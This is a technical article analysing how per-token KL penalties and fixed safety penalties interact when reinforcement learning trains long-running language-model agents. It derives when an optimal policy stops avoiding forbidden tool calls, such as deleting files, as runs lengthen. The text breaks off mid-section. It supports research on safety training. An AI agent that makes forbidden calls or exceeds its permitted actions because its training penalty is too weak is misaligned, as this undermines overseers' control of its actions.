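# Per-token KL penalties and fixed safety penalties in long agent trajectories

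## The training objective and the two kinds of penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring the text it produces and adjusting the model to make higher-scoring text more likely. Developers first used it widely to fit chat models to human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and now also use it to train agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Two kinds of penalty often enter the score. A divergence penalty discourages the model from drifting from an earlier version of itself and accrues with every token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes. A safety penalty discourages forbidden acts and is usually a single amount. As agent runs grow from hundreds of tokens to tens of thousands, the divergence penalty can accumulate over more tokens while the safety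 penalty stays the same size. Whether this weakens the safety penalty depends on exactly what the training objective adds up.

### Policy, reference model and trajectory

The model in training is the policy, written π. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given everything in its context. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen model that does the same. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says this is usually the instruction-tuned model from which training starts, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint. Trainers keep the policy close to the reference model because optimizing too hard for a score can make the policy degenerate. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. The most popular safeguard is a penalty for distance from the reference model, which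 most RLHF implementations use as of 2026.

The log-ratio is the log probability of a sampled token under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model. For example, if there are only two possible next tokens, the reference model might give each a probability of 0.5, while the policy has moved to 0.57 and 0.43. The log-ratio is then ln(0.57/0.5), or about 0.13, when the policy samples the more likely token, and about −0.15 when it samples the other. A single log-ratio can be negative, but the average weighted by the policy's probabilities cannot, and here it is about 0.01. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

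Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent's run, or trajectory, as a task prompt followed by alternating model outputs and environment replies, ending with a final model output. Each model output is a turn and usually contains many tokens. In their set-up, the reward arrives once, at the end of the run.

To learn from that reward, the trainer has to identify which choices helped. The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward from the same point before choosing. A positive advantage makes the action more likely at the next update, and a negative one makes it less likely. Many systems use a cruder method that gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training assigns credit to individual actions,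 that an agent's wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

### The objective

With τ for a trajectory in which the model writes T tokens, the objective is

J(π) = E[ R(τ) − c·V(τ) − β·(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) ]

where

ℓₜ = log π(yₜ | hₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ | hₜ)

Here E is the average over trajectories the policy produces, and R(τ) is the task reward, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. V(τ) is 1 if the trajectory contains a violation, such as a forbidden tool call, and 0 otherwise, and c is the fixed safety penalty for a violating trajectory. The t-th token the model writes is yₜ, and hₜ is everything in its context at that moment, including tool output. The KL coefficient β converts nats into units of reward.

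Apart from the safety term, this objective is standard. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), which studies self-reflection in trained models, uses the task reward minus a weight times the summed token log-ratios. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses the same structure with one log-ratio per action instead of one per token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gets the same total but puts the reference model's log probability inside the reward and treats the policy's own contribution as a separate bonus for randomness.

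### Why the divergences add up, and why tool output drops out

The chain rule for KL divergence gives the sum of log-ratios an exact meaning. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the rule in its textbook form, in which the divergence between two joint distributions over a pair of variables equals the divergence over the first variable plus the average divergence over the second given the first. Applying the rule token by token turns the divergence over a whole text into a sum. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, state the result for language models. The divergence over the full response is the sum, across positions, of the expected divergence between the two next-token distributions, with the expectation taken over prefixes generated by the modified model. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence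 gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states the same identity for responses of random length, the case that matters for agents.

For an agent, the probability of a whole trajectory also includes the tools. With x for the prompt, a for model outputs and o for tool outputs, it is

P(τ) = p(x) · π(a₁ | x) · P_env(o₁ | x, a₁) · π(a₂ | x, a₁, o₁) · …

The probability under the reference model is the same product with π_ref in place of π. In the ratio of the two, p(x) and every P_env factor cancel, because the search engine or code interpreter responds the same way whichever model calls it. Only the model's own tokens remain, so the logarithm of the ratio is exactly the sum ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, accordingly sum the divergence over the agent's actions alone and draw the tool's replies from the environment.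 *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses this factorisation for tool-using models and notes that the tool responses come from a process independent of the model's parameters. That condition would fail if one of the tools were a second copy of the policy, in training at the same time, and the copy's tokens would then count toward the sum.

Tool output still matters indirectly because it is part of the context hₜ and affects every later token. A surprising search result can produce a context in which the policy differs sharply from the reference model.

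In software, the cancellation has to be implemented explicitly. The policy and the reference model each assign a probability to every token in the context, including text the policy only read, and their probabilities for that text will differ. Summing the KL penalty over every token would therefore penalise the policy for text it did not generate, so training code applies a mask. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for agents that work from images, sets the mask to 1 for action tokens and 0 for observation tokens. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) leaves search results and fetched pages in the context but excludes them from both the policy update and the KL term. *Search-R1* (2025), an early system for training models to use a search engine, performed consistently better with retrieved text masked out of the loss,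 although that comparison does not isolate the effect of masking the KL term.

### Where each penalty lands

Training usually works with a reward for each token. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, a method that trains for helpfulness and harmlessness with separate scores, give the common arrangement: a charge of β times the log-ratio at every token, and the score for the whole response at the last token only. With the fixed safety penalty included, that becomes

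rₜ = −β·ℓₜ  for every token before the last

r_T = −β·ℓ_T + R(τ) − c·V(τ)  for the last token

These terms sum to the bracketed expression in the objective. Dai and colleagues also apply their harmfulness score at the last token, and they split the KL penalty evenly between the helpfulness and harmfulness signals. They used a β of 0.1 and sequences of at most 512 tokens. Other systems add the KL divergence directly to the training loss instead of the reward, which changes which tokens the penalty is attributed to.

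A trainer can penalize a violation in several ways, and the differences between them grow with the length of the run. Suppose an agent makes one forbidden call at token 2,000 of a 50,000-token trajectory. If the trainer subtracts c at the violation, the penalty applies at the call itself and later rewards are unaffected. If the trainer subtracts c at the end, the total is the same, but the penalty arrives 48,000 tokens after the call, and training has to work out which action caused it. Discounting rewards by a factor of 0.9999 per token of delay would make this much harder, because less than 1% of the penalty would remain by the time it reached the call. Rafailov and colleagues note that RLHF typically uses no discount, which keeps the penalty at full size but still leaves training to identify the forbidden call.

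If the penalty applies to each violation, an agent that makes five forbidden calls loses 5c instead of c. If longer runs also offer proportionally more occasions to break the rule, the expected penalty grows with length much as the divergence penalty does. Dai and colleagues present both conventions, summing costs over steps in their general framework and assigning one cost per response in their language-model implementation.

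Reported agent training also includes penalties that are flat but not fixed. In *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on text and images, making several tool calls in one round sets the entire reward to zero. The penalty therefore equals whatever the run would have earned, so a run that was going to score zero anyway loses nothing. Repeated searches carry a separate penalty, even when the final answer is correct. The fixed penalty c, applied once per trajectory, is the simplest case to analyse and the one in which length should matter most.

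### The example that raises the question

Suppose a policy diverges from its reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token. The divergence could come from a small change at every token, like the shift from 0.5 to 0.57 above, or from one nat at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere. Suppose also that β is 0.01 and c is 1, the value of one successful task.

| Tokens the model writes | Divergence (nats) | KL cost | Fixed penalty c |
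|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 5 | 1 |

At 500 tokens, the safety penalty is twenty times the total KL penalty. The two are equal at 10,000 tokens, and at 50,000 the KL penalty is five times the safety penalty. These lengths are realistic. Zhang says early RLHF responses were typically about 500 tokens and agent runs are typically 100,000 to 500,000 or more, with one software-engineering setup averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Such totals can include tool output, which the KL penalty doesn't apply to, so a run with 50,000 tokens of the model's own writing is long but not extreme.

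The simple conclusion is that the KL penalty outweighs the safety penalty c in long trajectories, so a value of c that deterred violations in short runs will fail in long ones. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* makes a similar comparison for reasoning models, without a safety penalty. It finds that the KL penalty on a span of reasoning, typically 100 to 500 tokens, is two orders of magnitude larger than the KL penalty on the single decision to continue or stop.

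The claim needs three assumptions. One is that divergence grows in proportion to length. The table uses a rate of 0.01 nats per token for every run length, but the chain rule only makes the total a sum of per-token terms, which can vary in size. Ren and colleagues use the rule to show that if no token can exceed δ nats, a turn of L tokens cannot exceed L × δ. (They compare the policy before and after an update, but the same arithmetic applies to a reference model.) The true figure may be far below this upper bound. Token counts are also an imperfect guide to divergence. Splitting a word into more tokens does not necessarily increase its total KL penalty, because a token to which both models assign a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that rare words collect a larger total penalty because they split into more tokens, but it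 also notes that the later pieces of a word are largely deterministic.

The claim also assumes that the total divergence decides behaviour. It compares c with the KL penalty for the whole trajectory, but the relevant quantity might be the extra divergence that separates a safe course of action from an unsafe one. That extra divergence can be far smaller than the total, because a forbidden tool call may take only a few dozen tokens out of 50,000. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a related point about models rewarded for agreeing with a majority answer. Changing the whole chain of reasoning adds a penalty at every step, while changing only the final answer adds little, so training favours the latter.

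The remaining assumption is that training preserves the relative size of the two terms, so that a KL penalty of 5 affects the model's weights five times as much as a safety penalty of 1. Trainers commonly rescale rewards, compare trajectories within a group, and average over tokens before updating the weights, and these steps can change this ratio. *Long-MDR*, for example, averages its KL term over the tokens of each trajectory instead of summing it.

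## How divergence adds up over a long agent run

The simple example assumed a steady 0.01 nats per token at every run length. In practice, the rate could fall as a run goes on, or a few decisions could account for almost all of the total divergence. Measurements on trained agents show that the total becomes large, but they also suggest that token count predicts its size poorly.

### A measured total

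Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared agents before and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that scores each trajectory against others sampled for the same task. One of their test beds was Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, with a limit of 50 turns per run. For each recorded trajectory they calculated a cumulative log-likelihood ratio:

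LLR = sum over turns i of [ log π_RL(rᵢ | hᵢ) − log π_base(rᵢ | hᵢ) ]

Here rᵢ is everything the model wrote in turn i, including its reasoning, and hᵢ is the history before that turn. This is the sum ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T from the training objective, grouped by turn, with the base model as the reference. In successful trajectories, the ratio climbed over the run to about 228 nats for the trained model and reached about 26 for the base model.

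A ratio of 228 nats means that the trained model gives the trajectory a probability about 10⁹⁹ times higher than the base model does. Yet the base model gave the trained model's individual actions an average negative log probability of 12.20, not far above the 10.25 it gave its own. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training mainly changed how reliably the model strings plausible actions together. However, the 228 nats include the model's reasoning and the action figures do not, so a good part of the divergence may come from the reasoning.

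If every run had used all 50 turns, 228 nats would average about 4.6 per turn, and the average would be higher if runs were shorter. Calculating a rate per token would require the runs' token counts. At 0.01 nats per token, the model would have to generate 22,800 tokens in a run to reach the same total.

Length alone does not explain the gap between the two models. Zhu and colleagues paired trajectories from the same task whose token counts differed by at most 10%, and the gap was still 185.9 nats. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, the same comparison gave 805.8 nats, although its limit was only 24 turns. An agent with about half the turns can therefore diverge several times as much. (These gaps are not quite what a KL penalty measures. With unfiltered samples, the gap would equal the divergence of the trained model from the base model plus the divergence in the other direction.)

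The 228-nat figure is also an imperfect estimate of the KL divergence, because Zhu and colleagues averaged over successful runs only, and failed runs may have diverged by a different amount. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which favours text to which the sampling model assigns high probability.

The base model's 26 nats show that such choices matter. The average log ratio over all text sampled from the base model without adjustment cannot be positive, because it equals minus a KL divergence. Keeping only successful runs can raise this average to at most ln(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate. A model that succeeded once in a thousand attempts could reach 6.9 nats this way, while 26 nats would require a success rate of about one in 200 billion. Most of the 26 nats therefore probably come from the sampling settings, which probably inflate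 the 228 nats as well.

The KL penalty for 228 nats, in units of reward, varies widely across common values of β. The last column of the table gives a limit on the divergence of an optimal policy when the task reward is between 0 and 1 and there is no safety penalty.

| KL coefficient β | Cost of 228 nats | Most divergence at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.228 | 1,000 nats |
| 0.01 | 2.28 | 100 nats |
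| 0.1 | 22.8 | 10 nats |

The limit holds because a policy can always stay identical to the reference model and incur no KL penalty. An optimal policy's penalty therefore never exceeds its gain in reward, which here is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues used a β of 0.001, at which 228 nats give a penalty of 0.228, less than a quarter of the reward for a successful task. (Their GRPO objective includes the KL term separately from the reward, so training did not subtract 0.228 from the reward itself.) At a β of 0.01 or 0.1, a fully optimized policy would not have moved so far.

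At the optimum, the total KL penalty cannot exceed the largest possible gain in reward, so divergence cannot keep growing in proportion to length indefinitely. A safety penalty of 1 raises that largest gain from 1 to 2, which still rules out the KL penalty of 5 in the earlier example of a 50,000-token run. Divergence per token would have to fall as runs grew longer. Actual training can overshoot the limit because it uses noisy samples and often a rescaled objective.

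### Where in a run the divergence falls

Reinforcement learning seems to barely change a model's next-token distribution at most positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared these distributions on competition mathematics before and after training a 32-billion-parameter model. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, and at more than 98% with SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe.

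The few tokens that did change had a large effect on accuracy. In one experiment, the base model wrote the answers, but the SimpleRL model supplied the tokens at positions where the two models diverged. About 38 substitutions per response, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 8% to 25%, matching the SimpleRL model's own accuracy.

If agents behave similarly, total divergence depends on how many consequential choices a run contains. Thousands of tokens of routine copying or formatting might add almost nothing. Divergence would still grow roughly in proportion to run length if consequential choices came at a steady rate. The evidence is indirect, because the team studied single responses and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed about 0.69 nats per token. KL divergence has no such cap, so a few extreme tokens could contribute more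 to a KL total than these results suggest.

*Sparse but Critical* also reports that average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. An agent writes many responses in one run, so this pattern might occur once over the whole run or repeat in every response.

*TurnOPD* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured divergence turn by turn, although between a student model and a stronger teacher. It studied on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the trajectories and training reduces its KL divergence from the teacher at every token. The test tasks were ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and multi-hop search, in which answering a question takes several searches. In both, the KL divergence was highest in the early turns. The first three turns accounted for nearly half of the total KL loss on ALFWorld and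 38–40% on multi-hop search.

The table below compares the deepest third of turns with the shallowest third. Zhou and colleagues left out turns that too few runs reached. The ranges cover the early and late phases of training.

| Deepest third of turns | ALFWorld | Multi-hop search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total KL loss | 3.6–4.5% | 11–13% |
| KL per token, relative to the shallowest third | 31–42% | 90–92% |
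| Share of runs that get that far | 18–23% | 16–17% |

The loss shares are small partly because many runs had already ended. In multi-hop search, KL per token barely fell with depth, so a run that continued kept accumulating divergence at nearly its initial rate. This is close to the proportional growth assumed in the simple example. On ALFWorld, the rate fell by more than half, so the total grew more slowly than the token count.

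Zhou and colleagues argue that a low KL late in a run need not mean that the two models agree. As a run fills up with the student's own output, more of the next token is dictated by context: a repeated phrase, a copied name or a closing bracket. They describe each model's next-token distribution as a mixture of a shared, forced part with weight λ and a free part where the models can disagree:

π_student = λ·p_forced + (1 − λ)·p_student,free

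π_teacher = λ·p_forced + (1 − λ)·p_teacher,free

The measured KL divergence is then at most (1 − λ) times the divergence between the two free parts. If the free parts differ by 1 nat and context determines 90% of the probability (λ = 0.9), the measured value is at most 0.1 nats.

As evidence, Zhou and colleagues compare successful and failed runs. On ALFWorld, the successful runs mostly had the higher KL, increasingly so at later turns, although one would expect the teacher's predictions to differ more from those of a failing student. The proposed reason is that failing agents fall into loops, where both models can easily predict the next token. In multi-hop search, the failed runs had the higher KL, mainly in early turns. The ALFWorld pattern fits the compression argument, but it would also appear if successful runs reached situations where the two models differ more.

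For distillation, compression is a measurement problem, because a low KL can hide a disagreement that training should correct. A KL penalty is computed from the measured divergence, so compression reduces the penalty itself. An agent stuck in a loop could write thousands of tokens and incur very little penalty. If the ALFWorld pattern also held for trained policies and their reference models, selecting successful trajectories, as Zhu and colleagues did, would overstate average divergence.

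That assumption may well not hold. A student starts far from its teacher and moves closer during training, whereas a policy usually starts as a copy of its reference model and moves away, possibly at different points in the run. On ALFWorld, the student's high KL in early turns dropped within the first 20 to 30 training steps. Zhu and colleagues found that their trained agents chose no better than the base model early in a run but pulled ahead later. After an error, the trained agents made the better choice in about two-thirds of cases. Better choices don't measure KL divergence, but they give some reason to expect reinforcement learning to change later turns too.

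### Long passages and short decisions

Where divergence occurs in a run affects which behaviours a KL penalty discourages most. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* reports a gap, based on a theorem, between the KL penalty for a passage of reasoning and the penalty for a single decision. A passage of L tokens adds L log-ratios to the penalty, while a decision to stop or try again, treated as a single token, adds one. The immediate KL penalty is therefore proportional to length for a passage and roughly constant for a decision.

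The word "immediate" matters. The derivation subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so every action is also charged for the divergence that comes after it:

cost of a passage = (amount proportional to L) + (expected cost of what follows)

cost of a decision = (roughly constant amount) + (expected cost of what follows)

Deciding to try again adds the expected divergence of another long passage, while deciding to stop adds none. The proof accounts for this, so the theorem does not show that every short decision adds little divergence once we count what follows from it.

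The proof also assumes much of the proportionality it concludes. It assumes a typical size for the log-ratios and adds up their absolute values, ignoring that positive and negative log-ratios offset each other. In the earlier example, where the policy moved from 0.5 to 0.57, the log-ratios were about 0.14 in size but averaged only 0.01. Over 100 tokens, the absolute values sum to about 14 nats, while the expected divergence is about 1 nat. A decision can also be the kind of token that training changes most, which would narrow the difference further.

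According to a footnote in the paper, GRPO and older RLHF methods both put the KL penalty in the reward. Standard GRPO instead adds a KL estimate to the loss, so it does not penalize a decision for later divergence. The difference in immediate penalty remains under either placement. *Don't Peek at the Answer* derives this difference for GRPO's own estimator, r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The estimator is never negative, so departures from the reference model at different tokens cannot cancel.

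*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* trained models on four-digit by five-digit multiplication and tested them on problems of other sizes. On three-digit by six-digit problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning reached 90% accuracy, compared with 49% for a model trained to imitate worked examples that included self-correction. The reinforcement-learning model was also much better at rejecting its own wrong answers on hard problems. These results are consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning improves decisions more readily than long passages, but comparing two training methods does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, and none of the experiments test safety.

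The distinction still helps with a safety-relevant choice, such as whether to make a forbidden tool call. Suppose the reference model would make the call half the time and the policy has learned to make it 1% of the time. The divergence at that choice is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

At a β of 0.01, this divergence adds a KL penalty of 0.0064, compared with a fixed penalty of 1 for the violation. If the reference model would make the call 99% of the time, the divergence rises to 4.5 nats and the KL penalty to 0.045. Both KL penalties are the same whether the run is 500 or 50,000 tokens long.

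If the agent's later writing diverges about equally whether or not it makes the call, most of a total like 228 nats is irrelevant to the choice. The comparison changes if the safe route requires a long workaround that the reference model would rarely write, because the KL penalty on the workaround counts against the safe choice. It also changes if the agent faces the choice repeatedly. A hundred separate choices like the first one would add 64 nats of divergence, which lowers reward by 0.64 at a β of 0.01.

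Tool calls are usually short compared with the text around them. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, before reinforcement learning, actions made up between 2.6% and 15.3% of the tokens that models wrote in four agent environments. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote about 2,100 tokens, about 7% of them actions. But an agent may choose a tool while reasoning, and part of the divergence would then fall in the reasoning before the call.

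Refusals in chat models can add little KL divergence for the same reason. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions and found that the KL divergence between them was much higher over the first few tokens of a response than later on. The comparison used harmful answers written by another model, so it doesn't directly measure the KL divergence of the models' own refusals. In a second experiment, closer to that case, starting the base Llama model's response with a short refusal phrase reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Once a refusal has begun, the base model tends to continue it, so the remaining tokens should add little divergence.

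A refusal that the model reasons its way to can incur a larger KL penalty than a stock opening phrase. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method that trains reasoning models to think through the safety of a request, produced a high KL divergence from the base model that persisted through the reasoning and the final answer. On general tasks, the divergence stayed very low. The total penalty for this kind of refusal would therefore grow with the length of the reasoning, while the penalty for a stock opening phrase would stay about the same however long the response.

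## What a fixed penalty achieves at the optimum, and how large it must be

The exact formula for the optimal policy under the training objective shows that a fixed penalty reduces the odds of a violation by the same factor at any run length, provided that runs without a violation earn as much task reward as runs with one. Length still matters indirectly, because a longer run can give the reference model more chances to violate, and avoiding all of them takes more divergence from that model.

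### The optimal policy

Suppose first that tools respond deterministically, so that the policy's own tokens settle how a run goes. Training then amounts to choosing a probability for every possible trajectory, and the best choice is

π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp( (R(τ) − c·V(τ)) / β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum takes the reference model's probability for a trajectory and multiplies it by a factor that depends only on the trajectory's reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference model as a prior belief and the exponential factor as evidence that updates it.

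To see why this is the optimum, rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of π*:

R(τ) − c·V(τ) = β·[ log π*(τ) − log π_ref(τ) + log Z ]

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model's terms and leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so only π* maximizes the objective. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by differentiating the objective, with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1.

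The formula needs a correction when tools respond randomly, because an agent can change the probabilities of its own actions but not those of a tool's replies. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives the general version, which applies separately at each state s:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( A*(s, a) / β )

Here A* is the "soft" advantage of action a, which counts later KL costs as well as later rewards and assumes the agent acts optimally afterward. Suppose a command randomly turns out to be a violation half the time, with penalty c = 1 and β = 0.1. Its expected penalty is 0.5, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of issuing it rather than an equally rewarding safe action by exp(−5), or about 0.007. The trajectory formula would multiply those odds by about 0.5, as if the agent could choose the harmless tool replies. The calculations below assume deterministic tools.

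### The odds of a violation

Adding up the formula over all violating trajectories and over all clean ones gives the odds of a violation at the optimum:

odds under π* = (odds under π_ref) · exp(−c/β) · G

G is the reference model's average of exp(R/β) over violating runs, divided by the same average over clean runs, where R is the task reward. If task rewards have the same distribution in both groups, G is 1 and the penalty multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(−c/β), regardless of the number of tokens.

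With c = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The optimal policy violates in about one run in 22,000 if the reference model violates in half of its runs, and in about one run in 220 if the reference violates in 99% of them.

In the earlier example, a 50,000-token run had a KL penalty of 5 and a safety penalty of 1, but only the extra divergence that clean behaviour requires offsets the safety penalty. By the chain rule, the total divergence has three parts: the divergence in how often runs violate, the divergence within violating runs and the divergence within clean runs. If doing the task well takes the same divergence with or without a violation, that divergence adds the same KL penalty either way, so it gives the policy no reason to favour violating runs over clean ones.

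Task reward can offset the penalty more directly. Suppose every violating run succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while every clean run fails and earns 0. Then G is exp(10), or about 22,000, which exactly cancels a penalty of 1, and the optimal policy violates as often as the reference model. If even 1% of the reference model's clean runs succeed, G falls to about 100, and the same penalty cuts the odds of a violation about 220-fold relative to the reference model.

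No finite penalty eliminates violations because, as Dymetman points out, the optimal policy gives some probability to every trajectory the reference model could produce. If all trajectories earn the same task reward, increasing the penalty moves the optimal policy toward the reference model conditioned on no violations, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Of all policies that never violate, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. Korbak and colleagues describe such a target for a chatbot that must never swear, in which text with a curse word gets probability zero and all other text keeps its original relative probabilities.

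### How length returns

The formula contains the reference model's odds of a violation over the whole run, and these can grow quickly with length. Suppose a run contains n decisions at which the agent could violate, and the reference model does so with probability h at each, independently. The reference then stays clean throughout with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. Turning it into a policy that always stays clean takes

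−n · ln(1 − h) nats

which is proportional to n. The penalty contributes c/β nats in the other direction. The two balance at

n* = c / ( β · (−ln(1 − h)) )

where about half of the optimal policy's runs are clean. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, n* is the point at which the evidence against violating is just strong enough to offset the prior in favour of it.

With c = 1, β = 0.1, equal task reward and a reference policy that has a 50% chance of a violation at each decision, the crossover comes at about 14 decisions. The optimal policy avoids any violation in about 96% of runs with 10 decisions, but in only about 2% of runs with 20. The table gives the crossover for other values, with c still at 1.

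| Violation rate per decision (h) | Nats per clean decision | n* at β = 0.1 | n* at β = 0.01 | n* at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 14 | 144 | 1,443 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 95 | 949 | 9,491 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 995 | 9,950 | 99,499 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 9,995 | 99,950 | 999,500 |

These numbers are counts of risky decisions, not tokens. An agent that reads files for 100 turns and has one chance to delete something faces one risky decision. But if every turn offers a chance to violate, the crossover can fall within realistic run lengths. With h = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a run of 64 turns has no violations about 96% of the time at the optimum, and a run of 128 turns has none about 3% of the time. With β = 0.001, or with a reference model that is already safe, the crossover occurs at a length far beyond that of most runs.

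The change is abrupt because the trainer subtracts c only once. After the first violation, the policy incurs no penalty for further violations, so the optimal policy goes back to imitating the reference. In the example with 20 decisions and h = 0.5, a typical run contains about ten violations. The optimal policy avoids a violation at the first decision 51% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference, because avoiding a violation now gains little if a later one is nearly certain. With 10 decisions instead of 20, that figure rises from 51% to 98%.

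Independence between decisions is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that half of the reference model's runs contain no violations and the other half contain one at every decision. The average violation rate per decision is still 0.5, but half of the runs are clean, whatever n is. Staying clean then takes only 0.69 nats of KL, and the effect of c doesn't shrink as runs get longer. A developer could estimate the probability of a clean run by sampling the reference model on full-length tasks and counting the clean runs. Calculating it from the violation rate on single decisions, as if they were independent, could greatly overstate the KL needed to stay clean.

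A safe route can also incur a large KL penalty because the reference model rarely writes it. If the reference completes the route with probability q, moving nearly all runs onto it incurs a KL penalty of −β·ln q. For example, if the reference gives the tokens of a 100-token workaround an average probability of about 0.87 each, it completes the workaround about once in a million attempts. Adopting the workaround then takes about 14 nats, which is a KL penalty of 1.4 at a β of 0.1. That is more than a fixed penalty of 1, and the KL penalty would double for a workaround twice as long. More generally, a lemma in *Don't Peek at the Answer* shows that the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to length if a strategy must depart from the reference at a constant fraction of positions and each departure adds at least some minimum amount. A long workaround made mostly of routine text would not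 meet this condition.

The optimal policy can partly avoid these costs by taking less risky routes through tasks. Suppose the reference is equally likely to take a route with 10 risky decisions or one with 2, each with h = 0.5. Among clean runs, the optimal policy takes the second route 256 times as often as the first, because the reference is 256 times as likely to stay clean on it. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in a grid world with a cliff. Agents received a bonus for keeping their choices random, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, apart from a constant at each step. With a fence along the cliff, agents kept away from the edge, where fewer actions were available, and they stayed further away as the bonus increased.

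### Charging once or for every violation

If the trainer subtracts c for every violation, the reward becomes a sum over decisions and the optimal policy can treat each decision separately. The odds of violating at each one are

( h / (1 − h) ) · exp(−c/β)

With h = 0.5, c = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy commits a violation at about one decision in 22,000. A run of 20 decisions then has no violations about 99.9% of the time, compared with 2% when the trainer applies the penalty once per run.

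Avoiding violations for all 20 decisions incurs a total KL penalty of about 1.4 under either rule. If the safety penalty applies at most once per trajectory, this exceeds the penalty of 1 for giving up on safety. If it applies to every violation, imitating the reference incurs an average safety penalty of 10. The KL penalty for staying safe and the expected safety penalty for imitating the reference then both grow in proportion to the number of decisions, so their ratio stays the same.

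Run length still matters somewhat, because each decision has a small chance of a violation. In this example, about half of all runs with 15,000 decisions would contain at least one violation. A developer who wants a fixed failure rate per run, rather than per decision, therefore has to raise c as runs get longer, but only slowly. Cutting the violation rate per decision tenfold requires raising c by 2.3·β, or 0.23 here.

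A per-violation penalty also requires a rule for what counts as one violation. If an agent deletes a folder of 1,000 files with a single command, that could count as one violation or as 1,000, and the total penalty would be 1,000 times larger in the second case. A monitor that checks only the final state of a run may be unable to count violations.

### Three bounds on the penalty

Research on safe reinforcement learning offers several rules for choosing a penalty. Most of it concerns robots and simulated control tasks, where conditions differ from those in language-model training in ways that change which penalty to choose.

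Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider an agent that earns a reward between r_min and r_max at every step, in a deterministic environment. Some states are not yet unsafe but lead inevitably to an unsafe state, like a car moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The analysis assumes that an agent in such a state reaches an unsafe one within H steps. From then on, the agent stays there and receives −C at every step for ever. With a discount factor γ below 1, safe actions are always better than unsafe ones if

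C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

The proof compares the best unsafe outcome with the worst safe one. An unsafe action earns at most r_max for H steps and −C thereafter, while a safe action leads to at least r_min at every step. Requiring the first total to be less than the second gives the bound.

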